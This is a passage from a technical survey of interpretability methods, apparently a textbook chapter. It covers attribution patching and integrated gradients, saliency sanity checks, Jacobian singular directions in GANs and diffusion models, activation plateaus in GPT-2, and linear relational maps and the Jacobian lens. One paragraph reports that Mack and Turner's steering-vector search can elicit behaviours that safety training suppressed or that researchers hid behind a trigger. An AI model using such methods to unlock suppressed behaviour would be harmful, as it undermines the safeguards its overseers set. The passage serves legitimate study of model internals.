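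The original paper on integrated gradients argued that it is the only method with certain desirable properties. Later researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness from four other sets of conditions, but users of the method still have to choose the baseline.

#### Tests on larger models

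Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the sizes of predicted and measured effects in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Besides integrated gradients, they tested a second-order estimate,

Δ̂ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Two backward passes are enough to compute the extra term without building H, because differentiating ∇M · δ gives Hδ. They also split the replacement into five smaller steps and applied the second-order estimate to each.

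The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For the factual prompts, the replacement came from putting a random token in the third position.

| Model and task | Gradient | Second-order | Second-order, 5 steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
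| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

On the names task in GPT-2 and Llama, curvature accounts for most of the gradient's error, since methods that follow the curve remove more than 80 per cent of it. In the factual rows, both refined methods should reproduce the measured effect with enough steps, but they leave an error of 40 per cent or more. In Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five changed almost nothing. The cause could be either very sharp bends between the steps or a mismatch between the replacement that Zhang and Wang measured and the one they multiplied by the gradient. The factual figures are therefore weak evidence about how nonlinear these models are.

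The refined methods also require a lot of computation. A path for one head gives an attribution for that head only, so ten steps for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task. Actually patching every head would take 1,024 forward passes and give the exact effects. Even the one-step correction takes more computation per head than a real patch. Moving all the components along one shared path takes much less computation, but each attribution then also depends on how the other components move.

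### Patching with frozen slopes

Modifying the gradient with the relevance rules from the last section takes less compute. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which computes the same product as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the slope from these rules. The rules here include freezing the attention weights. Relevance patching still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

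The comparison of relevance patching with measured effects used 100 pairs of prompts from the names task and eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, two Pythia models, two Qwen2 models and Gemma-2-2B. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where the replacements tend to be large, and less for attention outputs. In GPT-2 Small, it also did better on the first MLP layer, which works almost like an extension of the embedding and for which plain gradients give poor estimates.

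A correlation of 0.956 means that the estimates are close to a linear function of the measured effects, but not necessarily close to the effects themselves. Estimates that were all three times too large would have a correlation of 1. A few very large errors can also reduce a correlation to nearly zero when most of the estimates are reasonable, so the correlation of 0.006 doesn't show that plain gradients were useless for every layer.

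Relevance patching also can't replace the repair for saturated attention, because it freezes the attention weights and so gives every query and key an estimate of zero. Changing the backward pass doesn't always help, either. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, which adjusts how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation, and found it significantly less accurate than plain gradients for individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks. This may be an unfair test, since GIM's developers designed it for connections between components, but it does show that a rule can improve one kind of estimate and make another worse.

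### Attributions that hardly depend on the weights

In patching, researchers can check each estimate against a measured effect. Saliency maps usually have no such standard, so Adebayo and colleagues tested a weaker requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. They randomized the weights either cumulatively from the top layer down or one layer at a time, and some methods produced maps that barely changed.

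Methods that multiply by the input are especially prone to this problem, because their maps can show the input's shape regardless of the model's weights. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applied gradient times input to a classifier of handwritten digits trained on randomised data, and the map still showed the shape of a 3. Black background pixels have a value of zero, so their product with any gradient is zero, which leaves the digit's outline visible. In the same paper, a map from relevance propagation still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of VGG-16.

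Plain gradients do better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the backward pass unmodified responds to randomised weights. For integrated gradients on an Inception image classifier, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

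*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the original test depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, even a random network's map may highlight it, because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass, both picked out the relevant object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still depend on the weights, and passing doesn't prove that its maps are correct.

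For the methods in this literature, the objection applies mainly to the step after the Jacobian. The ordinary Jacobian is a product of matrices that depend on the weights, so randomising the weights changes it. But a score that multiplies a Jacobian by an activation, as the detached Jacobian's token shares do, can show a pattern that comes from the activation. Attribution patching has a mild version of this problem, because δ is zero at every position before the first difference between the two prompts, and those positions would score zero in both a random and a trained transformer. It therefore helps to compare the scores across a sentence with those from an untrained model before interpreting their pattern.

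### What a complete attribution leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), make a more general objection to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over combinations of the other features. They prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, we can't conclude that using such an attribution to infer how the model would behave if a feature changed is better than random guessing, unless we make strong assumptions about the data or the training.

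In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Suppose f is 0 at the baseline and 5 at x. The attribution is then 5 whether f is still rising at x or has just passed a peak and is falling. We therefore can't infer from the attribution whether a small increase in x would raise or lower the output.

The theorem also applies to using attribution to find a change that would reverse a decision or to detect that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. Switching to another method of the same kind may not help much, because the usual axioms tend to lead to similar attributions (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025).

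The ordinary Jacobian isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the one-feature example, the derivative at x shows whether f is rising or falling there, but it is reliable only for small changes. The detached Jacobian's shares add up to the output, but they also depend on which factors one chooses to freeze, so it doesn't fit the theorem's definition exactly. It still has the same weakness as the methods the theorem covers, since the frozen slope of the SiLU function at x = −2 had the wrong sign.

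Patching largely avoids the problem because it concerns one specific change, from a to a + δ, and the total from integrated gradients equals the effect of that change. The theorem becomes relevant when someone uses the score from one replacement to predict the effect of another, for example by assuming that a head with a large effect for Mary and John would also matter in a sentence with different grammar.

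### Why order is easier to predict than size

The step size in patching depends on the two prompts, and it can be too large even for a second-order estimate. On the names task in Pythia-410M, adding the second-order term more than doubled the error, because the curvature at the starting point didn't hold over the whole step. Splitting the step into five smaller ones reduced the error to below that of the plain gradient.

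Most of the curvature comes from the network after the patched component. For neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with that of the rest of the network. The rest of the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Examining the component alone therefore doesn't show how reliable an estimate is.

This suggests that gradients should work better for later layers, which have fewer nonlinear steps ahead of them, but depth is at best a rough guide. In GPT-2, the rate at which the curvature changes along the replacement fell steadily with depth, from a median of 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. In Pythia-410M, the unreliable estimates clustered in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that matter most for the names task.

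The type of component seems to matter more. The method works better for single heads and neurons than for whole layers or the residual stream. Queries and keys are the main exception among small components, because they feed straight into a softmax. For neurons, patching the value after the activation function also helps because it avoids a linear approximation of that function, which is why Kramár and colleagues chose this point.

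The gradient can rank heads usefully even when it is badly wrong about the size of their effects. For the factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, its error on the five most important heads was 52 per cent of the range of effects, yet Kendall's rank correlation over all heads was 0.72. If there are no ties, the gradient put about 86 per cent of pairs of heads in the right order. In Pythia-410M the correlation was only 0.35, which corresponds to about 68 per cent of pairs.

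Errors in the estimates change the order of two components only if they are large enough to close the gap between the components' effects. If one head has an effect of 2.0 and another 0.1, halving the first estimate and doubling the second leaves them in the right order. An error that all components share, such as a common factor or a constant shift, doesn't change the order of signed effects. This is why *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, could use gradient estimates to decide which connections to remove from a network without needing accurate sizes.

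The ranking by estimated effect is least reliable near a cut-off. On the names task in GPT-2, the 20 heads with the largest estimates included 19 of the 20 with the largest measured effects. In one example from the same model, a layer 4 head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. For this head, the ratio of the second-order term to the gradient's estimate was 1.32, well above the 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang recommend checking the estimate. In Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about two thirds of those were false positives.

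On a single prompt, many components' errors in size have the same sign, so a few real patches can help correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) reported this in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up that shares two researchers with the earlier paper. They patched 256 MLP neurons per layer, some chosen to be representative and the rest for their large estimates, then shifted all the other estimates by the median error of the representative ones. Compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent in Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-32B, 256 neurons are about 1 per cent of a layer. The remaining errors added up to roughly 1 per cent of the total size of the effects.

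In Gemma-2-9B, the correction made the estimated effect sizes more accurate but changed little at the top of the ranking, since nearly all of the ten largest effects were found with or without it. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less reliable. They cut the error in average effects on factual prompts by 75 to 79 per cent in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On the names task in Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the error by 52 per cent, possibly because the calibration patches had concentrated on components with large estimates.

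## Experiments that push a model along its most sensitive directions

Patching replaces an activation with one from another text, while another kind of experiment shifts the activation along a direction taken from the Jacobian. Researchers compute the Jacobian's leading right singular vectors at one input, add a multiple of one of them to the activation, run the rest of the model, and see what changes. They then decide whether they can name the change. Much of the early work used image generators, where anyone can look at the result.

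### GANs

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, differentiated a generator followed by the first few layers of an image-recognition network, where distances approximate people's judgements of how similar two images look. They computed the right singular vectors of the Jacobian J and its squared singular values, which are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ.

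The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude, so the singular values spanned about half as many. A few dimensions accounted for most of the change in the image. In GANs trained on faces, moving along the top vectors turned the head or changed the person's apparent sex or age. In BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects, the top vectors changed head direction, distance and size, while lower-ranked ones changed the background, the shading or tiny details.

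Someone who tried random directions could easily miss this unevenness. The squared effect of a random unit step is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, so it varies less than they do. In BigGAN's 256-dimensional latent space, its standard deviation is about one eleventh of theirs. Most random directions therefore change the image at a similar, moderate rate.

The sensitive directions were also similar at different latent codes. Wang and Ponce took the singular vectors from one code and measured how strongly they changed the image at another. On a log scale, the correlation between these strengths and the second code's own eigenvalues averaged 0.93 in BigGAN and between 0.64 and 0.73 for the input codes of two StyleGAN models. Training seems to produce much of the unevenness in the spectrum. When they shuffled BigGAN's weights, the spectrum became flatter, and later layers no longer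 amplified the directions that the first layers amplified most.

Wang and Ponce showed edited images from four GANs to 185 participants to test whether other people could interpret the directions. Each trial applied one direction to five images. Some of the directions were random and perpendicular to the top 15 singular vectors.

| | Top 10 | Random | Bottom 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
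| Estimated size of change | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Consistency across images (9 = most similar) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing it (9 = hardest) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

Participants saw larger changes along the top directions than along random ones, even though the steps were 5 to 10 times shorter, and they found the changes more consistent but no easier to describe. This may be because a random direction outside the top 15 gets most of its effect from the largest remaining singular values, so the study partly compared the most sensitive directions with the next most sensitive. Even so, the study gives no evidence that the top singular vectors produce changes that are especially easy to describe.

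Several directions can also produce the same edit, because adding a vector from the insensitive part of the latent space to an interpretable direction hardly affects the image and leaves the direction just as interpretable. Wang and Ponce removed a large insensitive component from some previously published directions without changing their effects on the image. So the angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they produce the same edit.

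#### Editing one part of an image

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, wanted to edit one region of a picture, such as the eyes. They computed the Jacobian for that region's pixels only and found the direction v that changed them most. They then removed the part of v that lay along the directions with the most effect on the rest of the picture. If the columns of B₁ are those directions, the result is

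p = (I − B₁B₁ᵀ) v.

The same calculation gives the direction (5, −4) in the two-variable example. In the face images, the calculation reduced the mean squared change outside the edited region by 68 per cent for closing the mouth and by 29 per cent for closing the eyes.

A direction computed from one face also worked on most others. Zhu and colleagues applied it to 10,000 faces and used a segmentation model, which labels the parts of an image, to count the pixels that still belonged to open eyes or mouths. The eyes or mouth closed in about 90 per cent of the faces. Twelve students with a background in computer vision also compared smiles added by three methods, and gave Zhu and colleagues' method 56 per cent of their votes. SeFa, which takes singular vectors directly from the generator's weights without a Jacobian, got 38 per cent.

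The directions depend on patterns in the training data as well as on the region the user selects. It was hard to close one eye and leave the other open, presumably because few training photographs show people winking.

It is also unclear how many directions a region has. JᵀJ had full rank, so Zhu and colleagues split it into a low-rank matrix and a sparse one, and treated the sparse part as noise. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) tested this assumption by varying the strength of the noise removal. The estimated rank kept falling until the discarded part was more than half the size of the original matrix. The estimated number of directions therefore depends on a setting that the user chooses.

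### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from pure noise at time T and removes it in steps until time 0. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image. This network is usually a U-Net, which compresses the image into a small set of activations, called the bottleneck, and then expands them back to the image's size. Researchers have taken derivatives of several parts of this process.

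In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the Jacobian from the noisy image to the bottleneck. At time T, edits based on its top singular vectors changed a subject's age or species. At 0.6T, they changed finer details, such as facial expression or the colour of a nose. The researchers named the edits by looking at the pictures. Adding a multiple of a singular vector v sometimes gave a noisy image, so they instead added a multiple of the change that v caused in the network's noise estimate. The edits are therefore not strictly steps along singular vectors.

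Park and colleagues reused a direction on another image by mapping it to the bottleneck, projecting it onto the second image's leading directions there, and mapping it back. This worked well at time T and less well at 0.6T, where the leading directions differed more between images. A direction that added a beard also turned a woman into a man, which the researchers attribute to the training data containing few bearded women. In Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, some directions caused abrupt changes.

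In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) differentiated the noise estimate with respect to the bottleneck activations. In their face model this Jacobian would have 6.4 billion entries, so they used power iteration on several vectors at once. Moving along the resulting directions made small local changes, such as opening the mouth, closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows, and had similar effects on other faces.

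Changes in pose, gender and age came from a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most across many images. These are not necessarily the directions to which a given image is most sensitive. Haas and colleagues measured the effects of directions they found from labelled examples, but for the Jacobian directions they show only example pictures.

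A later method, LOCO Edit, uses the Jacobian of the map from the noisy image to the model's prediction of the clean image. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) describes this map as locally linear, so doubling a step doubles the edit, and a user can combine several directions. The Jacobian's rank was lowest at timesteps between 0.5 and 0.7, where 1 is pure noise. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) instead computes a Jacobian from the bottleneck to each region of the image and separates the directions that regions share from those specific to one region.

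#### How the choice of output reverses the ranking

For a given noisy image y, the predicted clean image D(y) determines the estimated noise, (y − D(y))/σ, where σ is the noise level. But the two have very different singular vectors. If J_D is the Jacobian of D, the Jacobian of the noise estimate is

(I − J_D)/σ.

In the earlier denoising example, the ideal denoiser multiplied one direction by 0.8 and another by 0.04. The noise estimate multiplies the same directions by 0.2/σ and 0.96/σ, so the direction that affects the clean image most affects the noise estimate least. Haas and colleagues avoid this reversal because they change the bottleneck while keeping the noisy image fixed, so the clean image and the noise estimate change in proportion.

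The formula for the ideal denoiser also explains why the clean-image directions tend to look sensible. The denoiser's Jacobian is proportional to the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, so its top singular vectors are the directions in which the clean image is most uncertain.

*Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the other ranking. It measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the score function, which for an ideal denoiser is the noise estimate multiplied by −1/σ. A step towards an unrealistic image is therefore longer than a step between realistic ones, so the shortest path between two pictures should pass through other realistic pictures. The paper uses this measure to interpolate between images and to correct the guidance that steers generation.

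*Geometric Decoupling* (2026) uses a Jacobian to diagnose instability in diffusion models that work on compressed images. It estimates the Jacobian with finite differences along random directions, which takes little compute but doesn't find the top singular vector. For example, projecting a vector from a 16,384-dimensional space onto 100 random directions typically keeps only 8 per cent of its length.

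### Why a classifier's directions look different

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed faint textures from the singular vectors of a classifier's Jacobians. Adding these textures changed the classifier's labels for most images and also caused other networks to mislabel images, so their effect can't be specific to one set of weights. A direction can therefore have consistent effects across images and networks without being interpretable. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many entries of the image the texture may change.

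Part of the difference is that people look at the output of a GAN, but at the displacement of a classifier's input, because that displacement is an image. A GAN's displacement is a list of numbers, so nobody expects it to look like the change it produces, such as a head turning. The change in the classifier's output is easy to name, for example "from dog to teapot", but it doesn't match anything a person can see in the picture.

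GANs also differ from ordinary classifiers in their training. A GAN learns to turn any typical latent code into a realistic image, so a moderate step usually leads to another realistic image. An ordinary classifier learns from photographs, which vary in only a small fraction of the possible directions in pixel space, so training may do little to correct strong responses in the other directions. Changes too faint to notice can also add up across VGG-19's 150,528 input numbers.

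Denoisers also take pixels as input, but the singular vectors of a bias-free denoiser's Jacobian follow contours and uniform regions. During training, these networks receive noise in every direction and learn to suppress whatever doesn't look like part of an image. Interpretability therefore seems to depend on whether training covers the directions along which researchers later push the model.

As with classifiers, real inputs probably produce only a small part of a language model's possible hidden activations, and ordinary training doesn't teach later layers to handle the rest. But a language model is also a generator, and its text can remain fluent after a push in an unusual direction, so readable output is weaker evidence about the direction than it may seem.

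### Plateaus in language models

If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and theory suggests that the network needs some way to correct the resulting errors. Small changes to a real activation should then have little effect. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim, 2024) tested this prediction by adding vectors of increasing length to activations in GPT-2. It found plateaus, where the output barely changed until the vector reached a certain length.

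These experiments usually measure change by the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities, which exaggerates plateaus. For short steps, the divergence grows with the square of the step's length, so its curve would start out flat even if the map to the logits were perfectly linear. Heimersheim also suggests measuring the distance between late-layer activations, which avoids this problem because for a linear map it grows in proportion to the step.

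Choosing a fair random direction for comparison is also difficult. A random vector with equal variance in every dimension had much less effect than one with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so comparing against the first kind would make almost any meaningful direction seem unusually influential. Heimersheim used the second kind and found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to steps towards another real activation than to steps towards a random vector.

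That result became less certain a few months later. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that the earlier directions had all involved subtracting the original activation. They built a new baseline without that subtraction and tested about 2 million tokens at layer 6, using vectors up to 101 units long, where the average distance between two real activations is about 82. Heimersheim now thinks the flawed baseline may explain much of the original difference.

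Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Earlier work had found that their reconstruction errors changed the output far more than random vectors of the same length, but the errors did not look abnormal when compared with the new baseline. The learned feature directions had more effect when the autoencoder used fewer features at a time, so sensitivity depends partly on how researchers divide up the activation. Lee and Heimersheim averaged over all tokens, which shows how much a direction matters overall but can hide plateaus. If each token's output jumps at a different distance, the average curve will rise smoothly.

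Other evidence for plateaus doesn't depend on a comparison with random directions. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions where the output hardly changes, with boundaries where it is highly sensitive. Similar prompts fell in the same region and led to similar predictions. The regions appeared to be much larger than the flat-sided regions on which, in theory, a ReLU network is linear, so the boundaries are not simply places where a single ReLU switches. The regions became more distinct during training and in larger models. Preliminary experiments in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024) covered models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

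The plateaus seem to come from the MLPs. In *Activation plateaus*, holding the MLP outputs fixed removed them, but holding the attention outputs fixed did not. The plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without normalisation, so they aren't just a side effect of rescaling the activation.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and matched some of their statistics to those of real activations, but the artificial ones still had no plateaus around them. A Jacobian computed at an artificial activation could therefore be quite different from one computed at a real activation nearby.

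#### Derivatives on a plateau

On a plateau, the Jacobian measures the local slope, which may have little to do with the nearest boundary. Suppose a step of length s along one direction produces the output 1/(1 + e^{−20(s − 1)}), and a step of the same length along a second direction produces 1/(1 + e^{−2(s − 3)}). The first direction has a sharp boundary at distance 1, and the second has a gentle one at distance 3.

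At s = 0, the slope is about 0.00000004 in the first direction and 0.005 in the second, so the Jacobian ranks the second direction as more than 100,000 times as sensitive. But a step of length 1.5 in the first direction raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1, while the same step in the second raises it by less than 0.05. A sharper boundary in the first direction would make the slope at s = 0 even smaller. If boundaries get sharper in larger models, a derivative taken well inside a region may become less useful for finding them.

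Real plateaus are probably not this flat, since attribution patching can often rank components roughly correctly. Integrated gradients can also account for a boundary along a chosen direction, but they don't help find that direction.

### Searching at a fixed distance

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) addresses this problem by searching directly for vectors with large effects. The method adds a vector of fixed length R to an early layer and trains it to maximise the change in later activations. When R is very small, the best vector is the top right singular vector of the Jacobian between the two layers. When R is larger, the search can find directions whose effects begin only beyond the plateau. In the example above, the search would choose the first direction at R = 1.5.

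The method needs only one prompt and no advance description of the behaviour. The vectors it found produced a variety of coherent behaviours, including some that safety training had suppressed, some that researchers had hidden behind a trigger, and capabilities that the model didn't normally show. This makes the method useful for finding out what a model can do, but it is less informative about what the model was doing on the original prompt, because the vector may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce.

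In a follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, they fitted a small network to the effect of such vectors across ten or more layers. For a displacement d, it predicts a change of

Σᵢ a(vᵢ · d) uᵢ,

where vᵢ is an input direction, uᵢ is an output direction, and a is a fixed function. If a is linear, this is just a matrix, and for small displacements the best fit with a given number of terms comes from the top singular vectors of the Jacobian. Mack and Turner compared this case with nonlinear choices of a.

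Besides capturing effects at a distance, a nonlinear function can help separate features that aren't perpendicular. Suppose a model has two features with input directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and each moves the output by the same amount in its own perpendicular direction. The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its top singular vector lies halfway between the two features, along (2, 1), and the other is perpendicular to it, so neither matches a feature.

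A linear fit can't correct this, because the original features and the singular vectors give the same matrix. When the function a is nonlinear, replacing the features with mixtures usually changes the predictions, so the fit can favour the features themselves. Mack and Turner report that the fitted weights were highly interpretable. The input directions worked as varied steering vectors whose effects generalised coherently, and ablating the output directions changed the model's behaviour predictably.

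Some evidence suggests that mixing features matters in real models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* took directions from pairs of contrasting prompts and compared each one with mixtures of two such directions. The models were more sensitive to the pure directions than to mixtures of the same length. The effect was smaller for vectors from Mack and Turner's search and from sparse autoencoders, and it didn't appear for principal components or random directions. If singular vectors often mix features, as in the example, a plateau may extend further along them than along the features they combine.

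A steering vector can change a model's behaviour without being the direction the model itself uses. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts with one vector from Mack and Turner's method and reports hundreds of others, all perpendicular to one another, that produced very similar behaviour. The squared cosines between perpendicular vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so with 800 vectors the typical cosine is at most 0.035. Most of these vectors therefore have only a small component along any single direction. Either a slight push along one direction is enough to make the model write code, or the model can reach that behaviour in many ways.

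## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs to find directions tied to words

The same direction can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a direction in the model's activations represents a trumpet. Strengthening it raises the score of "trumpet" when the next word should name the instrument someone plays, "T" when it should be the instrument's first letter, and "yes" when it should answer whether the instrument is made of brass. The Jacobian from a single text therefore mixes the direction's general effects with effects specific to that text. Averaging Jacobians over many texts keeps the effects that recur and shrinks the rest, so the result depends heavily on which texts are included.

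### One map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged over texts that all express the same relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The rest of the model computes o = F(s). Linearising F at each of n example subjects sᵢ, with Jacobian Jᵢ, and averaging the results gives

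o ≈ W s + b, where W = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ and b = (1/n) Σ (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ).

Hernandez and colleagues call this affine map a linear relational embedding. They used eight examples per relation and preceded each example with the other seven, so that the model could tell what kind of answer to give. For most relations, results levelled off after about five examples.

The map worked better when they multiplied W by a factor β greater than 1:

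o ≈ β W s + b.

The factor β is needed because the averaged Jacobian, W, underestimates how much the output changes between subjects. The actual change was 2.5 times as large as W predicted for athletes' sports and 4.2 times as large for countries' capitals. This fits the earlier evidence that a slope measured at a real activation can understate the effect of a full replacement. If W is too small, the constant dominates and the map gives nearly every subject the same answer. Suppose the constant gives "piano" a score of 3.0 and "trumpet" a score of 2.0, and Miles Davis's activation adds 0.6 to "trumpet". The map's answer is still "piano". With β = 2.25, the activation adds 1.35 and the answer becomes "trumpet".

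Hernandez and colleagues set the correction to 2.25 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used that value for every relation. They measured faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matched the model's. The correction raised average faithfulness from 43 to 59 per cent.

Their dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including commonsense ones (bananas are yellow) and linguistic ones (the past tense of a verb). They tested each map only on facts that the model itself got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map recovered the object for more than half of the subjects. For some others, it failed almost completely. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method in the study reproduced more than 6 per cent of those answers. The worst failures were mostly relations whose answers are names of people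 or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

Faithfulness covers only the first token of the answer, so it can overstate how well the map works. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* repeated the measurement on another open model, OLMo-3-7B, and found that the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people when asked where each had studied. A map can match most of those answers by always predicting "University", without any information about the person.

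#### Using the map in reverse

To test whether the model uses these directions, Hernandez and colleagues inverted the map. If o is the output for "trumpet" and o′ the output for "guitar", the edit

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

should make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. An exact inverse works badly, because it divides by the singular values of W and so magnifies the directions that W barely responds to. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted only the part of W with the largest singular values. Edits became more successful as they kept more of these, up to about 256, and less successful beyond that. Faithfulness stayed about the same beyond 256, since directions with small singular values hardly matter when the map runs forwards.

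With the best layer and number of singular values chosen for each relation, the edits succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average. This was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation. An edit only has to move the activation far enough in a useful direction, so it can work even if the map predicts poorly. The edits are therefore better evidence that the directions affect the model's output than that the relation is linear.

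The maps can also reveal facts that the model isn't about to state. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and the model almost always gave the false answer. They then applied the map for the relation (here, capital city) to the activation at the subject ("England"). The true answer ("London") was among the map's top three tokens for 71 per cent of 11,891 such prompts.

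#### What the constant contributes

Each of these maps is for one relation, and the constant b seems to hold most of the information about which relation it is. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* tested this on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The capital-city map produced the correct capital for 12 of them. When its matrix was replaced with the one from the largest-city map, the number correct stayed at 12. Using the capital-city matrix in the largest-city map reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. The constants alone produced no correct answers. So the matrix mostly carries information about the subject, and a similar matrix works for both relations.

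This makes it plausible that one matrix could be useful for reading activations in general, with no particular question in mind.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in July 2026, averages over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

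where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The average covers 1,000 prompts resembling the model's pretraining data, every source position t in them, and every target position t′ from t onwards. For most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they actually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

The later positions matter because a model often computes something long before outputting it. At the token "Davis", the next word is unlikely to be "trumpet", but that word could easily come up a sentence later. In a prompt of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs of positions link a position to itself. In the other pairs, a displacement can reach the target only through attention.

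To read an activation h, the researchers compute

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words. For a prompt that asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

If we added a small multiple of h to the activations at the same layer in many other texts, the final activations would move, on average and to first order, in the direction J_ℓ h. The words in the list are the ones that h would tend to promote across those texts, whether or not the model is about to say them in the current one. The formula doesn't estimate the model's output on the current text, because it has no equivalent of the constant b and multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation instead of a displacement.

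Subtracting a typical activation from h first can remove the answer, depending on the baseline. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* tested this with a related method, the entity lens, which averages Jacobians over a few people or countries in the prompt "{} is known for". For French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when the baseline was eight people who weren't French speakers, and worsened to 665 when it was eight French speakers. Without subtraction, the rank was 64 with the first group and 55 with the second.

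### J-lens vectors and the J-space

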